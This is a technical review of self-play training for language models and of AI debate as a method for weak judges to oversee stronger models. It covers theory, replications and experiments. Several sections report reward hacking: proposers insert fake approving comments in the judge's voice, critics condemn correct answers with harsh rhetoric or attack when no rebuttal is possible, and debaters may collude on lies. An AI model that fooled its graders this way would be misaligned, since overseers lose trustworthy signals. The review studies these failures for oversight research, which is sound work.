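Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems and two of science and general knowledge. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B:

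| Model | Start (%) | Imitation (%) | SPIRAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter result was consistent across three random seeds, averaging 44.5% with a spread of 0.5 points. Self-play beat imitation for every model, and using 52,000 games instead of 25,000 left Qwen3-4B-Base at 39.7%. Imitation alone produced more than half of the gain for both Qwen base models.

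Training against a fixed opponent worked much worse than self-play. After training on Kuhn poker alone, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.4% with self-play, 33.4% with Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite as the opponent and 29.6% with Mistral-Small-3. Both fixed-opponent averages are below the 34.0% the model started with, even though the model trained against Gemini went from never beating it to winning 62.5% of their games.

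Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. A model trained against a fixed expert at tic-tac-toe scored 88.0 in that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 for a model trained by self-play. At Connect Four, it scored 20.4 and the self-play model scored 30.7. A model trained against a fixed expert at Kuhn poker scored zero on all five other games.

In SPIRAL's self-play, the current model won 51–52% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. Players that cycled through the same strategies without improving overall could produce the same figure, so it isn't evidence of progress. The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. This is a better measure of progress because the model did not train against Gemini.

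### How much of the gain is new reasoning

Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach reasoning habits that carry over to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These figures show that the same habits occur in both settings, but not that the model learned them from the games. Case-by-case analysis is a standard mathematical technique, which the model could have learned before it played any games.

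The gains suggest that self-play mainly helps a model use abilities it already has. Base models improved by 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models in the table with more previous training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. The gains also overlap heavily with those from ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. That method alone took Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0%, slightly above SPIRAL alone. Using SPIRAL first raised the final score to 46.5%, and using it afterwards raised it to 47.9%.

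A more direct test is to give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and check whether the original solves just as many. Qi and colleagues used a test like this for self-grading, and *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* ran it on Absolute Zero. The trained models did better with few attempts and the original models did better with many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. SPIRAL's scores are all average accuracy on single attempts, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

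The choice of games may matter less than it seems. Training on Kuhn poker alone gave Qwen3-4B-Base 9.4 of the 10.5 points it gained from all three games. Adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the average from 43.4% to 41.3%, and only the combination of all three games did better than poker alone.

### Replications

Other groups have confirmed the direction of the effect, but mostly at a smaller size. For *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5% after training, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. The score on one of the competition sets fell from 50% to 45%. Feng and colleagues were comparing SPIRAL with their own method, which uses GPT-4 to reward general and well-developed reasoning and reaches an average of 43.3%. Using GPT-4 this way gives up one of the main attractions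 of games, a reward that doesn't depend on a judge being right.

Yuan and colleagues found that SPIRAL, starting from Qwen3-4B, gained 3.0 points on seven benchmarks, with almost all of the gain coming from two of them. Their own model, trained on two competitive games and one cooperative game, gained about 2 points when answering alone and 3.5 points inside an existing debate system. This suggests that practice with an opponent may help most when the model interacts with other models again.

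Li and colleagues put an imitation stage before SPIRAL's self-play, using the reasoning of Qwen3-32B as it played the same three games. The averages below cover 13 benchmarks, including logic puzzles:

| Model | Start (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
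| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added only 0.2 to 1.9 points. The runs lasted 200 steps, half as long as SPIRAL's, which may have limited the gain. However, Li and colleagues selected a checkpoint from each self-play run but used the final weights for imitation, which would favour self-play.

Imitating the same teacher on non-game reasoning problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8%, almost exactly the same as imitating its games. For that model, the teacher's reasoning seems to have mattered more than its game playing. But increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the number of examples held constant, raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

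The experiments support a real but variable gain, most of which probably comes from drawing out abilities the base model already had. Training against fixed opponents failed, which suggests that a changing opponent helps draw out these abilities. None of the experiments shows that a small board or card game teaches a kind of reasoning that the base model lacked.

### A procedure for a stable run

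1. **Check the payoffs.** Add up both players' rewards, including penalties for invalid moves or long answers. If the total varies, the zero-sum guarantee does not apply. Players with different jobs, such as a proposer and a critic, may also need different reward scales.
2. **Keep a baseline for each game and role.** A running average with a decay of 0.95 suits a few games that come up often. For hundreds of variants, play each one several times per update and combine its results with a prediction from similar games.
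3. **Start against the current policy and save checkpoints regularly.** Play the newest checkpoint against all the earlier ones. If it beats recent versions but loses to old ones, start drawing some opponents from a pool.
4. **Make small updates.** SPIRAL and GameSmith both use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for self-play, while GameSmith uses 10⁻⁵ for imitation. Liu and colleagues chose their settings in preliminary experiments, so the rate is a reasonable starting point for models of this size, not a known optimum.
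5. **Measure progress outside the game.** Use opponents and problems that play no part in training. Choose the checkpoint on one set of tests and report results on another.

Several warning signs appear before or alongside a fall in benchmark scores:

| Warning sign | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning becomes much shorter | Thinking collapse | Return to an earlier checkpoint and check the role baselines |
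| Gradients spike, then fall to nearly zero | The policy is settling on one fixed response | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| One role's payoff keeps rising | The roles are learning at different speeds | Check that the baselines are keeping up, and test each role separately |
| Draws become common | The players have mastered the game or, in bargaining, reached deadlock | Add new or harder games |
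| Old strategies or types of problem return | Cycling | Add past opponents and compare outputs across rounds |

Draws deserve particular attention in small games. In GameSmith's runs on the three SPIRAL games, draws rose from 7–13% of games at the start to 25–31% at the end, but with the larger collection they stayed at or below about 15%. Checking variety only within a batch can also miss repetition across rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that systems that write their own problems can keep returning to the same types of problem from round to round, even when each batch looks varied.

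## Designing a debate for a judge to score

In a judged debate, the reward comes from an outside judge, whereas consensus debate takes its labels from the debaters' own vote. The rules of a judged debate therefore have to make a true answer easier to defend than a false one. The original proposal gives a mathematical reason to expect this, but assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Researchers have since tried to remove that assumption and to find out which parts of a debate help a judge in practice.

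### The debate game

Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions whose answers a person could neither find nor check alone. Two debaters read the question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater trains to maximise its chance of winning. Only training requires the debate, so the finished model can answer without one.

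The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and self-play should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and subjects but not others.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. If one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, the Alaska debater might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater might reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to settle the point about passports instead of comparing everything about the two places.

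### Why a limited judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. Their judge H is a polynomial-time algorithm, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one model supplies an answer for H to check, the class grows to NP, which includes many puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. A debate adds an opponent. The answer to a question q is then "yes" if

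there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ … with H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The first debater chooses the odd-numbered statements (x₁, x₃, ...) to make the judge H accept, and the second chooses the even-numbered ones (x₂, x₄, ...) to make H reject. If both play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

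Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. She correctly reports four primes from 0 to 7, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob disputes the second count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After four divisions, she is defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a debate needs only 100 divisions, although counting the primes one by one would take impossibly long.

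The same method reduces a dispute about a million-step simulation to a dispute about one step in about 20 halvings. It fails if the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely.

The theorem describes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction. They warn that in practice a judge may accept a false statement that fits an existing belief, or lose track of a long argument. Training could also alternate between honesty and lying. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and a debater that starts lying again would then win for a while.

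The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images instead of language. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, an image classifier. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with the pixels the players chose. The players could not lie about a pixel and planned their moves by search, so the result is weak evidence about debates in language.

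### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half of the range Alice has misreported. A real opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after running debates between people.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. A number x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can say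 which. If the other debater, Bob, picks at random, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the range with the factor in each round, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in three rounds in a row. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and hard to check.

The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor x. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that the honest side can earn the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

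### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, who does not have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims, and Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim further, Bob estimates the probability of each part, and the process continues until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

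In each round, Alice's reward is proportional to

s(v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability for the chosen subclaim, and s is +1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round, v is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, v comes from a random draw based on Bob's estimates for the parts, so the reward tests whether his estimates are consistent. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

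Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she doesn't benefit from the obfuscation.

An honest prover can win if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose six of nine trials support a drug. The majority disappears only if at least two of those six are wrong. The expected number of wrong trials among the six is at most 6ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 3ε, and ρ is 3. In a proof with nine steps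 that all have to be right, the chance of failure can be as high as 9ε, so ρ is 9.

A dishonest prover can't gain by breaking these assumptions, because Bob can respond to a fragile or obfuscated argument with doubt. But the method also rejects a correct answer if the prover knows only fragile arguments for it. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in their original theorem.

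Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With q subclaims per round and d rounds, an opponent who picks at random catches a single hidden flaw about once in q^d debates. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after roughly ρ^d debates. For nine subclaims and three rounds, random picking takes about 729 debates, while prover-estimator debate takes about 27 if ρ is 3 and 729 if ρ is 9.

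The amount of computation the estimator needs is a more serious obstacle. The proof's upper limit on this amount, relative to the prover's, includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With nine subclaims, this factor is about 134 million. The guarantee that Bob needs only comparable effort therefore applies only when each round has very few subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will produce one.

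For experiments with language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend different roles for the two debaters, explicit probabilities, and several updates to the critic for each update to the proposer. The extra updates bring the critic close to a best response before the proposer changes again. This approximates a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

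### Choosing the rules

A developer can assign each debater an answer to defend or let the debaters choose. Assigning answers guarantees a disagreement and, when the true answer is known, lets the developer check whether the honest debater wins. In training, however, it rewards one debater for making a false answer convincing. If the debaters choose, neither has to lie, but they may pick the same answer, and then the judge hears no argument against it.

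In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with an answer when it found no fault. The two debaters could win or lose together, so the game was not zero-sum. In another 2026 experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. Irving and colleagues warn that debaters could collude on consistent lies if a game rewards them both for seeming honest. A critic that is free to agree therefore must not be rewarded just for agreeing.

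The developer also decides how many answers the judge considers. Two competing answers suit multiple-choice questions, because the judge only has to compare them. A single proposer and a critic suit open-ended work such as writing code, where the judge has to decide whether one answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend the second format, and both of the 2026 experiments use it.

In the digit game, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% accurate when the liar could change its story. Speaking last was also an advantage, though a smaller one when the liar had to commit. Without commitment, the honest player won 67.4% of games when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. With commitment, it won 87.4% and 90.4%. Irving and colleagues suggest removing any remaining advantage by having both debaters speak at once, or by running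 each debate twice with the order reversed.

The meaning of a good result depends on what the judge can see. In several earlier experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. If the passage stays hidden, the debaters need a way to prove that their quotes are accurate, because otherwise the judge can't settle a disagreement about what it says.

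The judge can name a winner or give a score. If the judge only names a winner, a losing debater has a reason to gamble, perhaps with a misleading claim that might succeed. Scoring discourages gambles that lower the debater's average result, but it requires the judge to make finer distinctions.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model grade a stronger one. The stronger model in each pair acted as both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged whether the proposer's answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. In the main baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. In two shorter formats, the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening verdict.

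They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. For each class of answer, right or wrong,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are right. The table gives differences in points on a scale of 100. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts, in a reviewed sample, for which the judge did its own checking.

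| Debaters / judge | Task | Full debate minus consultancy | Answer and critique minus answer alone | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
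| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge nearly always checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. The experiment can't show whether one condition matters more than the other, because there were only five pairs and the same two failed to meet both conditions.

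In the successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, but rejected right answers about as often, so the gains were not just a result of greater scepticism. Reducing wrong approvals is valuable in training because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that produced it.

With the critic's help, these judges scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could therefore have used the critic's verdict as the grade and done about as well. A separate judge might become more useful once the critic is trained to win and has an incentive to mislead, but this experiment didn't involve training.

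How much debate helped also depended on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 points and debate only from 83.3 to 83.7, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the advantage to 7.3 points, again mainly because consultancy improved. Adding a second consultant didn't significantly help this judge, so the critic contributed more than extra text.

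Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A debate that ended after the first critique was therefore as good as a full one for grading answers. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, for instance by giving debaters more varied practice.

### Testing a debate without training

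Better verdicts don't guarantee that a proposer will improve by pursuing them. Arcadia Alignment studied whether a proposer that wins more debates also gives more right answers, using selection in place of training. Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a pool and keeps the one with the best score. When the pool holds N responses and the draws are with replacement, the chance of keeping the response ranked i-th from the bottom is

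(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

If a player is equally likely to give either of two responses, keeping the better of two draws yields the better response with probability 3/4. Increasing the number of draws, n, selects more strongly for winning responses, somewhat as further training would.

In an invented two-player example of the method, the proposer has one right solution and one wrong one, and the critic has two critiques of each. The judge's score is the probability it gives to the solution being right.

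| Solution | No critique | First critique | Second critique | Average over critiques | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The calculation starts with the critic, whose objective is a low score. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three times in four, so the value of A is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.625. The proposer then uses these values for best-of-2 selection among the solutions.

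Without a critic, the proposer keeps B three times in four. Its accuracy is 25%, below the 50% expected from a random choice, because selection exploits the judge's mistake. Adding an unoptimised critic puts A ahead and raises accuracy to 75%. Optimising the critic widens A's lead but doesn't change the accuracy, because A was already ahead.

Optimisation matters when it changes the ranking. If the second critique of B lowered its score only to 0.50, B would average 0.70 without optimisation and beat A, but the best-of-2 critic would lower B to 0.60, below A's 0.625.

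For the real experiment, Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That is about 52,500 responses per question, at a cost of roughly $500. A smaller open model judged them. The 28 main questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, and Sonnet 4.6 solved each in at most 60% of its attempts.

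Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming questions, it raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic countered this on both the programming questions and the Lean proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made no measurable difference overall.

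Debate worked better than giving the proposer a longer thinking budget on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean. The general pattern also held on a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions.

The unoptimised critic's score in these results is an average over all 50 critiques, which makes this critic stronger than it sounds. A training run that used one critique per answer would get a much noisier signal. In a follow-up analysis, one of the discussion's participants found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one added little in most settings. So the experiment supports using several critiques, but it is weak evidence that a single untrained critique is enough.

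The averages also hide differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, optimising the critic helped by selecting critiques with numerical counterexamples. In one case, the proposer had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk. A weak critique left the judge's score at 0.59, while a stronger one lowered it to 0.0 by pointing out that the formula gives 6 for a very small case, where it claimed the correct value was 4. The correct value is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end point and then four on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it had accepted faulty arithmetic. A trained critic could learn to exploit a judge that makes this mistake by inventing counterexamples.

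The rebuttal results differ from those of Elasky and colleagues, possibly because the critics were given different instructions. A critic that must attack every answer will make false objections to right answers, which the proposer can correct in a rebuttal. There are fewer such objections to correct when the critic is allowed to agree.

The experiment was also limited because the debaters had no hidden reasoning. Critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. Best-of-N selection also chooses only among responses that the model already produces, so it can't reveal a trick that training would discover and repeat across questions, as when vote training taught a model to answer every problem with the number 1. Arcadia Alignment considers success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It may not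 even be necessary, because training might teach a critic to find counterexamples that none of the 50 samples contained.

### Checks before paying for training

1. Collect answers of known correctness and grade them with the critic and the judge separately. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, improve the critic first. Elasky and colleagues needed nearly 1,000 problems to detect differences of about 3 to 5 points reliably, so a few dozen are not enough.
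2. Read the judge's reasoning, and give it some false critiques of right answers. If it accepts them, a trained critic will probably learn to write more of them.
3. Compare debate with a stronger judge, a simpler judge prompt, the critic's own verdict and more thinking time for the proposer. One of these may give the same improvement at a lower cost.
4. Reverse the speaking order on the same questions, and add a rebuttal only if it improves accuracy on the intended task.
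5. Run a small best-of-N test. Ten solutions with ten critiques each take 110 responses, or about a dollar per question at Arcadia Alignment's average price. Plot accuracy against the judge's score as selection gets stronger. If accuracy falls while the score rises, change the judge or the rules before training, which would push the proposer much further in the same direction.

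## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Training debaters to win can teach them better arguments, but it can also teach judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. For example, a proposer can get the judge to accept a wrong answer, or a critic can get it to reject a correct one. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the proposer's answers are correct and how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, in addition to tracking the reward.

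### Debaters with assigned answers

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. They used multiple-choice questions about short stories, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the parts of it that they quoted. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading it.

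An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model played both sides. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated itself. For each turn in training, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, y₀ and y₁. The reward r for each speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed. A modified form of DPO then trained the model to prefer y₀ to y₁ with probability

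σ(7(r₀ − r₁))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the two speeches lead to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. If they lead to 0.70 and 0.69, it is 0.52, so near-ties barely affect the model. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs as equally clear preferences.

During training, the model's win rate against its other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The comparison was consultancy, in which the model argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

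The experiment also compared several ways of presenting arguments to the judge, with accuracy averaged over all the checkpoints:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides, and only the remaining 2 points could come from the debaters' replies to each other. Those points could also reflect the different objectives on which the debaters and consultants were trained. One-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, produced equally accurate verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation, the central mechanism in the original debate proposal, contributed little.

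Training changed how the models argued. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial one, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's new habits also worked on a judge it had not trained with. Across checkpoints, win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, which seem to have learned more about the training judge's particular weaknesses.

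### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their debaters could not learn to choose better ones, as a proposer that writes its own solution can. A 2026 run trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) discusses this run as concurrent work. In the shorter version, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then answered the critique, and the critic replied a final time.

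The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in both versions. Debate did better than training a lone proposer on the judge's verdicts, but not as well as training on true answers. When a Qwen3 model the same size as the debaters replaced the Llama judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of the longer version, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

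The proposer improved even as the judge deteriorated, probably because training, like GRPO, scored each solution relative to the average for the same problem. Suppose half the solutions are right, and the judge gives right ones an average of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5. The right ones then score 0.2 above the overall average. If a harsh critic lowers these scores to 0.5 and 0.1, the right solutions still score 0.2 above the average, so the proposer learns just as much. It stops learning only when the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge scores right and wrong solutions equally low.

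These results come from a single random seed. The researchers had also put more work into the debate prompts than the lone proposer's, which may have favoured debate. They limited each response to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues suspect was a way to weaken a model that had otherwise nearly mastered the problems. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit solutions into the limit.

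### The Gemini experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in the AIME competition. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

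The same weights played both roles. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote one reply, and the judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct. Both players could reason at length in private, but the judge saw only their visible responses. It voted eight times on each debate. If v of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the payoffs were

proposer: r = v/8

critic: 1 − r

When six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With a single vote, the same proposer would have earned 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. If the votes are independent, averaging eight of them reduces this random variation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Debaters also lost reward for bad formatting and overlong critiques, so the two totals did not always add up to one.

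Training had to assign credit to each turn separately. For each problem, the system picked one turn at random, generated any earlier turns once, and then sampled several alternatives for the chosen turn. It continued the debate from each alternative to a verdict and updated the policy only on the chosen turn. In a debate with one solution and one critique, about half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half trained the critic.

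The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the same judge graded the solution without a critic. A further run rewarded the proposer for matching the true answers. The other runs used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7 |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3 |

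Training on true answers shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. The share of the remaining gap that debate recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the top figure comes from a single run. The share would have been 57% if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

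### Why the judge's reliability matters more than two points

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. An invented example shows how this measure exposes reward hacking. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right at both stages of a run:

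| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, out of 70 | 65 | 69 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The reward has risen sharply, but the solutions are no better. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

In the real baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed at its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points because, on tasks where developers need an AI judge, they have no true answers to show them where accuracy peaks, so they are likely to train past it.

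Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, all approving the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Letter 9 may already be done, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so there are k + 2 possibilities for each combination of k letters remaining from the first seven. Adding these up over all the combinations gives 704. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128. It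 added invented approval around its answer, and the judge accepted the assumption.

Once the proposer has learned such a trick, it works on new problems too. When the reward was based on correct answers, it was much higher on training problems than on validation problems, but with a judge the difference was small. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical skills vary from question to question, while a judge's weaknesses are much the same everywhere. A high reward from the same judge on held-out problems may therefore show only that the hacking generalises, so it is reassuring only if someone also checks the answers independently.

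Even with the critic, the proposer still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same adversarial behaviour whether the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to find the strongest evidence against them.

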